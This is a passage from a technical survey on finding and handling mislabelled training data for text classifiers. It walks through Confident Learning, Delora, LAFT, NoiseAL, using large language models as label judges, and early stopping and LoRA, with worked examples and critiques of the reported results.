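Without added errors, the classifier reached 87.3%. The majority filter threw away a fifth of the correct examples but still gave the better result, both here and on average across the datasets. Brodley and Friedl conclude that keeping wrong labels does more harm than losing good examples, at least when data is plentiful. For small datasets they recommend the consensus filter.

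Voting helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. In this setting, the nearest-neighbour filter alone discarded 24% of the correct examples. If three classifiers each did that independently, all three would reject only about 1.4% of the correct examples, but the consensus filter discarded 7%. Even allowing for the weaker linear classifier, different algorithms trained on the same data seem to misjudge many of the same examples.

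The majority filter worked badly on one of the five datasets, which rates days in part of Australia from 1 (no bush fire) to 8 (severe fire). About 970 of the 3,450 training days had a fire, and the filter removed all but 49 of them before Brodley and Friedl had added any errors. They suggest that the weather measurements could not distinguish the levels of severity or that the ratings were too subjective. Either way, the classifiers couldn't reproduce the ratings, so the filter treated nearly every fire as a labelling mistake. Separating the detector from the final model didn't help here, because the detector was no better at the task.

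### Confident Learning step by step

This kind of filter treats every disagreement as an error, even when the classifier only slightly favours another class. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) kept the cross-validation but also estimated how many labels of each class are wrong. They released the method as the open-source package cleanlab.

Suppose a company has 1,000 customer messages, 600 labelled "billing" and 400 labelled "refunds".

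1. **Out-of-sample predictions.** Train a model on three quarters of the messages and record its class probabilities for the remaining quarter. Repeat until every message has a prediction from a model that never saw its label, and so cannot have memorised it.
2. **A threshold for each class.** Average the probability of "billing" over all messages labelled "billing", and do the same for "refunds". Suppose the averages are 0.9 and 0.6, because the model tends to be more confident about billing.
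3. **The confident joint.** For each message, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. A message labelled "refunds" with a 95% probability of billing counts as a billing message with the wrong label. One with 55% for billing and 45% for refunds reaches neither threshold and isn't counted, although a plain comparison of label and top prediction would have flagged it. The confident joint is the table of these counts.
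4. **Calibration.** Scale up each row of the table to match the number of messages that have that label.

| Observed label | Counted as billing | Counted as refunds | Not counted | Estimated billing | Estimated refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing (600) | 450 | 50 | 100 | 540 | 60 |
| Refunds (400) | 80 | 240 | 80 | 100 | 300 |

The estimated noise rate is (60 + 100) / 1,000, or 16%. The simplest version of the method removes the 130 messages that it counted under a different class from their label. Another version removes 160: the 60 "billing" messages whose predictions most favour refunds over billing, and the 100 "refunds" messages whose predictions most favour billing over refunds. The final model trains on the rest, with each class weighted to make up for the removed messages that truly belonged to it. Billing gets a weight of 640 / 540, or about 1.19, because an estimated 640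 messages are truly about billing and 540 of them have the right label.

Once the predictions exist, the remaining steps are quick. MIT's lecture notes *Label Errors and Confident Learning* report that these steps take three minutes for ImageNet, which has more than a million images. Producing the predictions takes most of the compute, since training four models, each on three quarters of the data, takes about as much as three ordinary training runs.

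Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds every label error even when the predicted probabilities are somewhat off. For example, an image of a dog might be labelled "fox", with thresholds of 0.8 for dog and 0.6 for fox. If the ideal probabilities are 0.9 for dog and 0.2 for fox, the method still identifies the image as a dog as long as the model's probability stays above 0.8 for dog and below 0.6 for fox.

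The proof also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which rules out instance-dependent noise. Like a second network, cross-validation offers little protection against a systematic mistake such as labelling double charges "refunds". The model that judges a message isn't trained on that message's label, but it is still trained on similar messages with the same mistake. Brodley and Friedl similarly warned that when a single procedure labels a dataset, a classifier's high accuracy on held-out examples may only mean that it has learned the procedure's systematic errors.

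### How well Confident Learning works

On CIFAR-10 images with 40% of the labels wrong, ordinary training reached 60.2% accuracy and Confident Learning reached 86.7%. Confident Learning caught 91% of the errors, and 78% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled. Its precision in selecting clean examples was therefore about 93%, compared with 60% for random selection, and its recall was about 83%.

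Most of the gain came from the cross-validation. Removing every image whose out-of-sample prediction differed from its label, much like a single filter from 1999, gave 83.9%, and the thresholds added about three points. To make the comparison with other methods fair, Northcutt and colleagues also trained with Co-teaching's exchange of low-loss examples, so the result isn't due only to splitting the data in advance.

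Naturally occurring errors are harder to find. Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 images the method flagged in ImageNet and found that 58% had a problem, which could be a wrong label, an image that fit several classes, or classes that overlapped. The rest were false alarms.

Their main test on text used Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars and a simple classifier. They estimated that fewer than 4% of the star ratings were wrong, too few to show a benefit from cleaning, so they built a training set of a million reviews that included about 244,000 flagged by their own methods. This raised the estimated noise rate to 24%. Cleaning then improved accuracy from 86.3% to 89.8% after 20 epochs. Part of the gain comes from the test's design, because they first raised the share of reviews that their methods flag and then used those methods to remove them.

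The Cleanlab tutorial *Text Classification with Noisy Labels* applies the method to 1,000 customer requests to an online bank. The method flagged 43 labels, including one that wrongly categorised a question about changing a PIN as a problem with payees. Removing the flagged requests raised accuracy from 87% to 90%, a difference of three messages in a test set of 100. Cleanlab warns that cleaning doesn't always help and recommends reviewing the flagged examples by hand.

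Shevchenko and Bruches ran a better-controlled test. They fine-tuned a Russian version of BERT on their three datasets, again with random removal as the comparison. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes.

| Dataset | Training examples | Removed | All data | Confident Learning | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts | 49,123 | 3.75% | 93.5 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| Acceptability of sentences | 8,524 | 18.4% | 66.4 | 62.6 | 61.0 |
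| Whether one text follows from another | 2,337 | 35.5% | 64.4 | 65.8 | 52.3 |

On the two smaller datasets, the flagged examples were clearly less useful than random ones. But cleaning improved the model only on the smallest dataset, and the gain of 1.3 points means little with about 290 test examples and a single random seed. On the sentence dataset, 1,289 of the 1,567 flagged examples came from the smaller class, the unacceptable sentences. The fire filter's removals had also been skewed towards the smaller class, though it was less selective.

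### Detectors trained on planted errors

A detector could also learn to recognise wrong labels from examples, but errors in real datasets aren't marked. In *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2022), Jia, Li and colleagues therefore changed some labels in a nearly clean image collection, trained a classifier on it and recorded the training dynamics. They then trained a second network, which reads sequences, to tell from this record whether a label had been changed. They found that this detector worked on other image datasets without retraining and beat the Area Under the Margin. A classifier must still be trained on each new dataset to produce the record.

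Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection*, did not use the clean collection. They copied a random tenth of the dataset, altered the images slightly, gave each copy a different label at random and trained a classifier on the dataset and the copies together. A random change sometimes restores the true label of an example that was already mislabelled, but with ten classes and 40% noise this happens to only about 4% of the copies. They then grouped the training records into two clusters, starting the "wrong label" cluster from the average record of the relabelled copies.

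Their detector had an average F1 score of 87.7% for finding wrong labels across nine kinds of noise in image data, compared with 83.7% for the Area Under the Margin and 81.5% for Confident Learning. They suspected that random errors are easier to detect than most others, so they added a loss term to bring the records of planted and suspected errors closer together. Any detector trained on randomly planted errors faces this problem, since real annotators seldom choose a wrong label at random.

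### Delora: two LoRAs on one model

*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) brings a separate detector to large language models. Its method, Delora, attaches two LoRAs to one frozen model, which is Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiments. The clean LoRA is supposed to learn the correct labels and the noisy LoRA the wrong ones. For every text, Delora computes the loss of the observed label once with each LoRA and applies a simple rule:

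An example is clean if its loss under the clean LoRA is lower than its loss under the noisy LoRA.

Suppose the review about cold soup has the wrong label "positive". If the clean LoRA gives that label a probability of 5% and the noisy LoRA gives it 60%, the losses are 3.00 and 0.51, and Delora flags the review. The noisy LoRA's loss is a separate threshold for each text, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. *Vision-Language Models Are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (2024) had already used a learned threshold for images, a negative text prompt for each class.

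Nothing in the initial setup makes the two LoRAs learn different things, so the training has to make them differ. It lasts eight epochs and combines three losses.

**Ordinary cross-entropy.** The model learns the observed labels of the whole dataset with both LoRAs switched on.

**Penalties on parameter change.** Delora measures how far each LoRA's weights have moved since the previous epoch and adds this to the loss:

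t^h₁ × (change in the clean LoRA) + t^(−h₂) × (change in the noisy LoRA)

Here t is the epoch, and h₁ and h₂ are positive numbers that the user sets. With both at 1, the penalty weight on changes to the clean LoRA rises from 1 in the first epoch to 8 in the last, while the weight for the noisy LoRA falls from 1 to 1/8. Because of the memorisation effect, the clean LoRA should learn the correct labels while it can still change freely, and the noisy LoRA should learn the wrong labels later. The formula doesn't quite match this description. If epochs are counted from 1, the two weights start equal and the clean LoRA has the heavier penalty in every later epoch, so the noisy LoRA is never the more restricted of the two.

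**A detector loss.** After two warm-up epochs, Delora also trains on examples of correct and wrong labels. The positive examples are the texts for which GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, chooses the same label as the dataset. The negative examples are texts with a label flipped at random to another class. The loss rewards a high clean probability for the positives and a low one for the negatives. With L_c and L_n for the losses under the clean and noisy LoRA, the clean probability should be:

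p = e^(−L_c) / (e^(−L_c) + e^(−L_n))

*Weed Out, Then Harvest* prints this formula without the minus signs, which reverses the rule. An example with a loss of 0.2 under the clean LoRA and 1.5 under the noisy one should count as clean. The corrected formula gives it a clean probability of 79%, but the printed version gives 21%. The corrected formula is the clean LoRA's probability for the observed label, divided by the sum of the two LoRAs' probabilities for that label.

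After this stage, a new classifier trains for six epochs on the clean subset and on the flagged examples after GPT-4o has relabelled them. None of the three detector losses depends on which examples Delora currently classifies as clean, so an early mistake in the selection can't reinforce itself.

### Delora's results on synthetic noise

The table shows percentage results at 40% symmetric noise, averaged over five random seeds. TREC sorts questions into six types, SST-2 labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and SST-5 grades such sentences on a five-point scale.

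| Dataset | Selection precision | Selection recall | Accuracy, no noise handling | Accuracy, Delora | Accuracy, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 99.28 | 96.44 | 90.20 | 97.60 | 98.60 |
| SST-2 | 99.95 | 86.34 | 64.62 | 95.75 | 97.03 |
| SST-5 | 96.37 | 93.59 | 49.59 | 55.62 | 58.05 |

On TREC, Delora recovers 7.4 of the 8.4 points lost to label noise. Its precision also stayed high in a harder test that used a small classifier's mistakes as the wrong labels, at 91.99% on SST-5 with 40% noise. Recall was weak on 20 Newsgroups, which has 20 classes. Delora kept only 59.56% of the correctly labelled posts there under 40% asymmetric noise. It also outperformed the other methods on three datasets with real labelling errors, and when used with several other classifiers.

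The comparison with small-loss selection doesn't establish how much better Delora is than a well-timed small-loss method, because the baseline barely detects mislabelled examples in the main tests. Its precision is about 81% at 20% noise and about 60% at 40%, while picking examples at random would give 80% and 60%. Tänzer and colleagues reached about 98% at 40% noise with a simple loss threshold on BERT, although for a different task and only random errors. The baseline in the Delora tests may have made its selection after the model had already memorised the wrong labels. Oddly, on TREC with 60% symmetric noise, the baseline's precision is 59%, far above the 40% expected from random selection.

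The baseline of asking GPT-4o directly whether a label is right is also suspiciously weak. At 20% noise on TREC, its precision is 70%, which is worse than selecting examples at random.

### How independent Delora's detector is

Delora separates the detector from the final classifier, but the detector gets its positive examples from GPT-4o, which adds a lot of outside information. GPT-4o chose the right label for 71.35% of the TREC test questions without fine-tuning. If it does equally well on the training questions and its mistakes fall evenly on the other five classes, then at 40% symmetric noise it would agree with the observed label on about 45% of the questions, and about 95% of those labels would be correct. Delora would start with roughly 2,200 labels confirmed by a second source, which Co-teaching and SelfMix don't get.

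Ablation experiments suggest that this matters. Without the detector loss, accuracy on TREC at 40% symmetric noise drops from 97.60% to 91.98%, slightly above the 90.20% from ordinary training. This test removes both the random flips and GPT-4o's positives, so it can't separate their effects. Removing the parameter penalties instead lowers accuracy by about as much, to 92.00%. A second experiment that also appears to remove only the penalties gives 77.82%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

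The results of the other methods in the comparison support the same conclusion. Co-teaching and SelfMix reached 90.98% and 90.52% in this setting. NoiseAL, which also uses a large language model, reached 96.54%, close to Delora's result.

The researchers also chose Delora's settings on a clean development set, and the best values of h₁ and h₂ changed with the noise rate. Delora doesn't need a manual loss threshold, but someone without clean data would have to guess h₁ and h₂ instead.

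Delora's result on TREC with 60% asymmetric noise is the clearest sign that its detector draws on information beyond the observed labels. In this setting, most questions of each type have the label of the next type, so the memorisation effect works against the detector, because a model that learns the most common pattern will learn the wrong labels first. Delora's selection precision was still 97.04%, compared with 40% for random selection. The observed labels alone could hardly have produced such high precision, and the most likely source is GPT-4o's agreement with some of them.

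## The view that a stronger language model should judge the labels

Delora probably kept working on TREC at 60% asymmetric noise because it had GPT-4o's labels as well as the observed ones. Some researchers build their whole method around giving the texts to a large language model, which they often call a judge, and comparing its answers with the observed labels.

The judge never trained on the practitioner's dataset, so it cannot have memorised the wrong labels. Small-loss selection only works during the few epochs before memorisation, but practitioners can use a judge at any time. Its answers also don't depend on what the smaller model has learned, so the two cannot reinforce each other's mistakes. The judge also has knowledge that the dataset may lack. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini detected products with the wrong brand better than hand-written rules did (F1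 score of 0.833 against 0.721), because it had learned how brands relate to one another. Background knowledge didn't help in deciding whether two entries describe the same product, and GPT-4o-mini only matched a simple count of shared words on that task.

The claim about memorisation is most likely to hold for private data, such as a company's customer messages. Most experiments use public datasets, which a large model may have seen in pre-training. If researchers flip some of the labels, a judge that remembers the originals will score higher than it would on new data.

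### What agreement with a judge is worth

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 customer messages are mislabelled, with the wrong labels spread evenly over the three other departments, and the judge picks the right department 75% of the time. It agrees with 6,000 of the 8,000 correct labels. It also picks the wrong department for 500 of the 2,000 mislabelled messages, but its choice matches the dataset's label for only about 167 of them. The judge agrees with about 6,167 labels in total, and 97.3% of them are correct.

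For symmetric noise with noise rate n, c classes and a judge with accuracy a, the selection precision is:

(1 − n) × a / [(1 − n) × a + n × (1 − a) / (c − 1)]

So a mediocre classifier can be excellent at detecting label errors, provided its own mistakes are unrelated to them. The flagged subset is much less pure. Of its 3,833 messages, 2,000 were correctly labelled, so discarding it would throw away a quarter of the good examples.

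### LAFT: easy clean, hard clean and true noisy

*Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced LAFT to sort that mixed remainder. Wang and colleagues had found that BERT's confidence hardly differed between correctly labelled and mislabelled examples, even early in fine-tuning. This conflicts with the long settling phase that Tänzer and colleagues observed. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate at least twice as high as BERT's developers recommend, which may have sped up memorisation.

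The judge was ChatGPT running on GPT-4. For every text it chose a label and gave a confidence for each class. LAFT then sorts the examples into three sets:

- **Easy clean:** the judge's label matches the observed one.
- **Hard clean:** the labels differ, but neither model is sure of any class. The judge's highest confidence, averaged over several slightly altered copies of the text, is below 0.8. BERT's highest confidence is below 0.8 − e^(−0.7t), where t is the epoch. This threshold rises from 0.30 in the first epoch to 0.77 in the fifth.
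- **True noisy:** every other disagreement.

Suppose the judge classifies the invoice request as billing with 97% confidence. The request is easy clean if its observed label is billing and true noisy if that label is shipping. The message about the app that crashed during payment has the observed label "technical support". It would be hard clean if the judge predicted billing with 70% confidence and BERT did so with 60% in the fifth epoch.

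LAFT trains BERT on the easy clean set with ordinary cross-entropy. For a hard clean example, it trains BERT on the observed label at full weight, plus a small extra target for any class that both models favour. The weight of this extra target is the sum of the models' confidences minus 1.5 times the threshold, so in the crash example billing gets 0.7 + 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.77, or about 0.15. For a true noisy example, LAFT drops the observed label and trains BERT towards the judge's confidences for all classes. Another term raises BERT's confidence in its prediction when that confidence is already high.

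LAFT's sorting rule oddly uses BERT's highest confidence in any class, so a disputed example goes into the true noisy set even when BERT is confident in the observed label. Under small-loss selection, that confidence would count as evidence that the label is right.

With 20% symmetric noise, the judge classified only 75.34% of the 20 Newsgroups training texts correctly. But 99.46% of the labels in the easy clean set, which are the labels it confirmed, were correct, close to the 99.6% the formula gives. On AG News, a set of news articles in four classes, the figures were 81.41% and 99.03%.

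The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The last three datasets have real errors from automatic labelling.

| Dataset and noise | Plain BERT | Best competing method | LAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, 40% symmetric | 71.74 | 74.16 | 76.93 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 40% asymmetric | 59.65 | 70.99 | 81.97 |
| AG News, 40% symmetric | 78.33 | 80.26 | 88.61 |
| AG News, 40% asymmetric | 76.35 | 83.07 | 90.12 |
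| SemEval, 16% | 70.61 | 73.41 | 73.56 |
| TREC, 39% | 67.42 | 69.83 | 72.34 |
| Hausa news, 50% | 47.80 | 48.34 | 51.71 |

LAFT beat the best competitor by 3 to 11 points on the synthetic noise and by 0.2 to 3.4 points on the real errors. At 60% symmetric noise on 20 Newsgroups, LAFT reached 70.79%, while the judge scored 75.34% on the training texts, so using the judge's labels alone might have worked better.

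LAFT's largest gain did not reappear in a later test. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* tested LAFT with Llama 3.1 8B on 20 Newsgroups at 40% asymmetric noise, and accuracy rose only from 63.79% to 64.37%, compared with a 22-point gain for BERT in the original paper. The change of model may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

### NoiseAL: clean examples in the prompt

LAFT asks the judge about every text without giving it any examples from the dataset, so the judge can't learn a company's own conventions, such as whether a double charge belongs to billing or refunds. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents NoiseAL, which uses small models to find trustworthy examples and puts them in the large model's prompt.

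The small models are BERT and a BiLSTM, an older kind of network without pre-training, which memorises wrong labels sooner. After two warm-up epochs, NoiseAL applies two tests to each example. It checks whether each small model gives the observed label a probability above a running average of that model's highest probability for the text. This is roughly a check that the model predicts the observed label and is growing more confident. It also fits a Gaussian mixture to the losses and compares the clean probability with a fixed cutoff. The results decide how NoiseAL trains on the example:

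1. In the clean set, both small models pass the first test and the clean probability is high. The small models train on the observed labels with cross-entropy.
2. In the purified set, both models pass but the clean probability is low. The large model, GPT-3.5, relabels these texts. Its prompt contains the five most similar texts from the clean set with their labels, and it answers five times with step-by-step reasoning. The majority answer becomes the new label.
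3. In the hard set, only one model passes and the clean probability is high. NoiseAL blends pairs of these texts, as SelfMix does.

Some of GPT-3.5's new labels will be wrong, so the small models learn from them with reversed cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the prediction and the label. Once a finite constant replaces the logarithm of zero, this loss is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives the label. When that probability falls from 50% to 5%, ordinary cross-entropy grows more than fourfold, from 0.69 to 3.00, but the reversed loss less than doubles, so a badly wrong label has less influence on training.

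Yuan and colleagues counted the correct labels in each set on TREC with 20% asymmetric noise. By the sixth epoch, 99.3% of the clean set's 3,167 labels were correct. In the purified set, 133 of the 915 observed labels were correct, and relabelling raised that to 907. The hard set's labels were 80.6% correct, hardly better than the 80% in the whole dataset.

GPT-3.5 scored only 61.60% on the TREC test questions without examples, and in the third epoch it relabelled 63.78% of the purified set correctly. That accuracy rose to 99.13% three epochs later, which suggests that the examples and the choice of questions matter far more than what GPT-3.5 had learned in its own training.

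On TREC with 40% asymmetric noise, plain BERT reached 85.72%, the best competing method 89.00% and NoiseAL 95.80%. BERT trained on clean labels reached 97.20%. When the errors came from hand-written labelling rules, NoiseAL beat plain BERT by 11.5 points on another version of TREC, by 10.0 on SemEval and by 6.1 on ChemProt. Yuan and colleagues used a clean development set to choose the models they reported.

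The ablations don't isolate the large model's contribution. Without the purified set, accuracy at 40% asymmetric noise fell to 79.89%, below plain BERT. Three of the other four ablations also did worse than plain BERT, so the versions with a part removed are not sensible methods in their own right.

### An ensemble of four models

LAFT and NoiseAL mainly use errors that researchers or automatic rules introduced. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for mistakes that human annotators had left in published datasets. They drew 160 examples from each of four datasets whose labels record whether a generated text is consistent with a source text.

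Four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) each judged every example with four prompts. Nahum and colleagues averaged the probabilities for "consistent" and for "inconsistent" separately, then used the label with the higher average as the ensemble's label and that average as its confidence. Wherever the ensemble's label differed from the dataset's, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing either label, and then discussed the cases on which they disagreed.

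| Dataset | Ensemble disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements that were label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column follows from the other two. Overall, fewer than half of the disagreements were label errors, though that is still far above the 13% rate among all examples. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident, the share rose to over two-thirds. In one case, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016 and the generated text said the same, but the dataset marked the pair as inconsistent. The ensemble gave "consistent" a 98% probability, and the experts agreed. Adding models to the ensemble made detection better and more stable.

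The experts rechecked only the disputed labels. Mistakes that the ensemble shared with the annotators counted as correct, so the error rates for these samples are minimums. This also favours the ensemble in any accuracy comparison, because a recheck could only move a label towards the ensemble's answer. Nahum and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models after removing or flipping the labels that the ensemble disagreed with at high confidence, which improved results by up to 4%.

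### GPT-4o as a detector

GPT-4o did much worse in the tests of Delora. As a zero-shot detector, with no examples in its prompt, it had a precision of about 70% on TREC and 60% on SST-5. Precision here is the share of examples kept as clean that were correctly labelled, so these figures can't be compared with the two-thirds from Nahum and colleagues, which is the share of flagged labels that were actually wrong.

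GPT-4o classified each label directly as clean or noisy. Having it label each example itself and comparing that label with the observed one should work far better. The last column applies the formula above to GPT-4o's test accuracy, about 71% on both datasets, assuming that its mistakes are independent of the noise.

| Dataset and symmetric noise | Random selection | GPT-4o's direct verdict | Expected from comparing labels |
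|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 20% | 80% | 70.4% | 98% |
| TREC, 40% | 60% | 70.2% | 95% |
| SST-5, 20% | 80% | 60.9% | 97% |
| SST-5, 40% | 60% | 59.9% | 93% |

The last column is believable because LAFT reaches 99% on its easy clean sets. The results for direct verdicts are odd for a detector, since precision and recall are almost identical in all four settings and precision barely changes when the noise doubles. Either the prompt was poor or the reported figure isn't quite selection precision. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using a judge, but it is a good reason to ask the judge for a label instead of a verdict.

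### Mistakes that judges share with annotators

The independence assumption is the weak point of this approach, because judges' mistakes follow patterns. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged whether answers to factual questions were correct and agreed with human annotators 95.3% of the time. It accepted only 0.5% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge disagreed with human labels on 13.6% of texts, mostly because it marked texts as hateful when people had not. Adopting that judge's labels would replace scattered human errors with a consistent bias, which a model learns much more readily.

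The harm is worst when the dataset and the judge tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a dataset labels 40% of its double-charge messages as refunds when they belong under billing, and the judge independently makes the same mistake on 40% of all the double-charge messages. They agree on the correct label for 36% of the messages and on the wrong one for 16%, so only 69% of the confirmed labels are right. If the judge labelled every double-charge message as a refund, all the labels it confirmed for these messages would be wrong.

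Real judges tend to choose the confusable option. Khan and Misri had a second model label their test messages, and in 16 of its 33 disagreements over a choice between options, it picked the alternative that their fine-tuned models most often confused with the right answer. A language model had already screened their data, but screening cannot remove an error that both passes make.

Using several models doesn't guarantee independence either. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited the answer keys of cybersecurity tests by flagging each question on which at least half of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, then checked 998 of these questions against authoritative sources. It found that the key was wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%, so the models had mostly made the same mistake. In the remaining cases, the answer was uncertain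 or both the key and the models were wrong. Human reviewers confirmed 46 of 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions. Checking sources was much more reliable than voting, which suggests letting a judge look things up where the task allows it.

A small set of trusted labels would show which way a judge is biased. Merdjanovska and colleagues found no error pattern common to all their machine-written label sets, so we can learn little about one judge's bias by measuring another's.

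### When the judge is the better classifier

A large model that is good enough to judge the labels may also be able to do the task itself. The table compares the test accuracies of GPT-4o without fine-tuning and Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned with LoRA, both taken from the Delora paper.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | Llama, clean labels | Llama, 40% symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 71.35 | 98.60 | 90.20 |
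| 20 Newsgroups | 72.15 | 88.14 | 72.78 |
| AG News | 84.52 | 96.16 | 88.39 |
| SST-2 | 91.51 | 97.03 | 64.62 |
| SST-5 | 70.51 | 58.05 | 49.59 |

On four of the five datasets, clean labels made the small model clearly better than GPT-4o, so separating the data has an obvious purpose there. On SST-5, GPT-4o beat the small model by 12 points even though the small model had clean labels, so Delora was cleaning data for a task that GPT-4o already did better. SST-5 has been public since 2013, and GPT-4o may have seen its labels, but as judges improve, they will beat small models trained on clean labels on more tasks.

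On many tasks, language models that haven't been fine-tuned aren't yet good enough to judge the labels. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compared models on sorting reports of events into nine categories. The best commercial model without fine-tuning, Google's Gemini Flash, reached 65.9%, while the weakest fine-tuned model reached 72.9%. In *VRLLM* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 10,000 of a company's transactions without any training examples. It separated the two classes much better than earlier models did, with an average score of 0.26 for positive transactions and 0.09 for negative ones. But at the false-positive rate the researchers had set, it caught no positive transactions. Whether a transaction is positive seems to depend on patterns in the company's own data. A model that doesn't know those patterns can't check the labels either, at least without clean examples in its prompt.

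Where the judge does perform better, the main remaining reason to fine-tune is cost. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, found that fine-tuned encoder models cost 10 to 100 times less to run than prompted large models, and were faster by a similar factor. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, judging 10,000 training messages once, with 500 input tokens and 20 output tokens each, would cost about $1.55. Classifying a million messages a day at the same token counts would cost about $155 a day, or $57,000 a year.

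On a task like SST-5, the practitioner could train the small model on the judge's labels and ignore the original ones. The small model would then learn the judge's mistakes along with its skill, as the small models of Merdjanovska and colleagues did. A practitioner can also keep both models and send the large one only the cases the small classifier is uncertain about. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which this came within about 2% of the large model's accuracy at half its latency.

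## The view that all examples should be kept

Discarding the examples flagged as mislabelled removes correct labels as well as wrong ones. In the earlier example of a judge that checks customer messages, it would remove a quarter of the correct labels. Some researchers would avoid this loss by training on the whole dataset. Some of them argue that pre-trained models resist wrong labels well enough with little help. Others accept that wrong labels do harm, but would reduce the influence of each doubtful example instead of removing it.

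### Plain BERT with early stopping

Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT ignores random errors for several epochs, but they used clean held-out data to decide when to stop. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, stopped training by accuracy on held-out data with the same kind of noise as the training set. This method works for symmetric noise. If 40% of the held-out labels are wrong and there are four classes, a model that is right 90% of the time matches about 55% of the labels, and one that is right 80% of the time matches about 51%. The wrong labels lower both scores, but the scores still rank the epochs correctly.

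When 70% of the AG News training labels were randomly wrong, plain BERT's test accuracy fell by only about 10%. This may be partly because the correct label was still the most common one in each class, at 30% compared with about 23% for each wrong label.

Training BERT on Hausa and Yorùbá news that a program had labelled with word lists lowered its accuracy by as much as 35% compared with training on clean labels. The rule for the class "Africa", for example, used a list of African countries and their capitals. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong.

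Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by comparing losses at the moment training stopped. A randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one more than 90% of the time under injected noise, and clearly less often under rule-based noise. A rule might label a football report "Africa" because it mentions Nairobi. Since that reason is visible in the text, BERT can learn the mistake as easily as it learns the task. The held-out labels contain the same mistakes, so early stopping can't be relied on to catch this.

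Their case for training on everything rests more on how little the alternatives helped than on BERT's robustness. They tried four methods, including Co-teaching, which they gave the true noise rate. The best method beat plain BERT by less than 4% under injected noise and by less than 1.5% under rule-based noise. SelfMix's gains at the best epoch were similarly small under asymmetric noise. LAFT later gained about 4 points on Hausa news, but it also used GPT-4's labels.

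### What LoRA can and cannot memorise

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, so it may lack the capacity to memorise many wrong labels. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, tested this on BERT with LoRA and three similar methods. Each cell in the table gives the highest test accuracy during training, then the average over the last few epochs, both in per cent. BANKING77 is a dataset of customer requests to a bank, sorted into 77 types. The last column shows CleaR, the paper's own method.

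| Dataset and noise | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with CleaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 60% symmetric | 47.9 / 35.5 | 48.2 / 46.1 | 50.0 / 48.9 |
| SST-5, 60% instance-dependent | 44.8 / 38.9 | 44.2 / 39.8 | 46.5 / 44.8 |
| BANKING77, 60% symmetric | 78.2 / 58.5 | 81.9 / 77.5 | 84.2 / 83.5 |
| BANKING77, 40% asymmetric | 66.9 / 54.6 | 64.5 / 61.8 | 68.9 / 68.1 |

LoRA protects a model that trains for too long. On BANKING77 with 60% symmetric noise, it ended 19 points ahead of full fine-tuning. The benefit at the best epoch is much smaller, and under asymmetric noise LoRA's peak was 2.4 points lower than that of full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues found the reason in the training losses, where LoRA and similar methods fitted the correct labels less well when the dataset also contained wrong ones. A small module has little capacity, and fitting the wrong labels uses some of it.

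Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, explains the limited memorisation theoretically. A LoRA update of rank r to a d by k weight matrix has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom, or independently varying values. When a dataset has more examples than that, there are ways of labelling it that no such update can fit. A rank 8 update to a 768 by 768 matrix has 12,224 degrees of freedom, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. In an experiment on AG News, LoRAs of rank 2 and 4 could not fit all the labels at high noise rates even after 50 epochs, while those of rank 32 and 64 came close at 40% noise.

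The theorem, however, covers a single matrix. Steele's model, DistilBERT, has six layers, and the LoRAs changed two matrices in each. At rank 8 that makes about 147,000 degrees of freedom, more than the 120,000 training examples in AG News. Steele also advises using a lower rank when the data is noisy, but by the paper's own formula, noise changes the best rank only slightly. The formula makes the best rank proportional to (1 + noise rate) raised to the power −1/(2α + 1), where α describes how easily a low-rank update can capture the task and is usually between 1 and 2. For α in that range, going from clean data to 40% noise lowers the best rank by at most 11%, for example from 8 to about 7.

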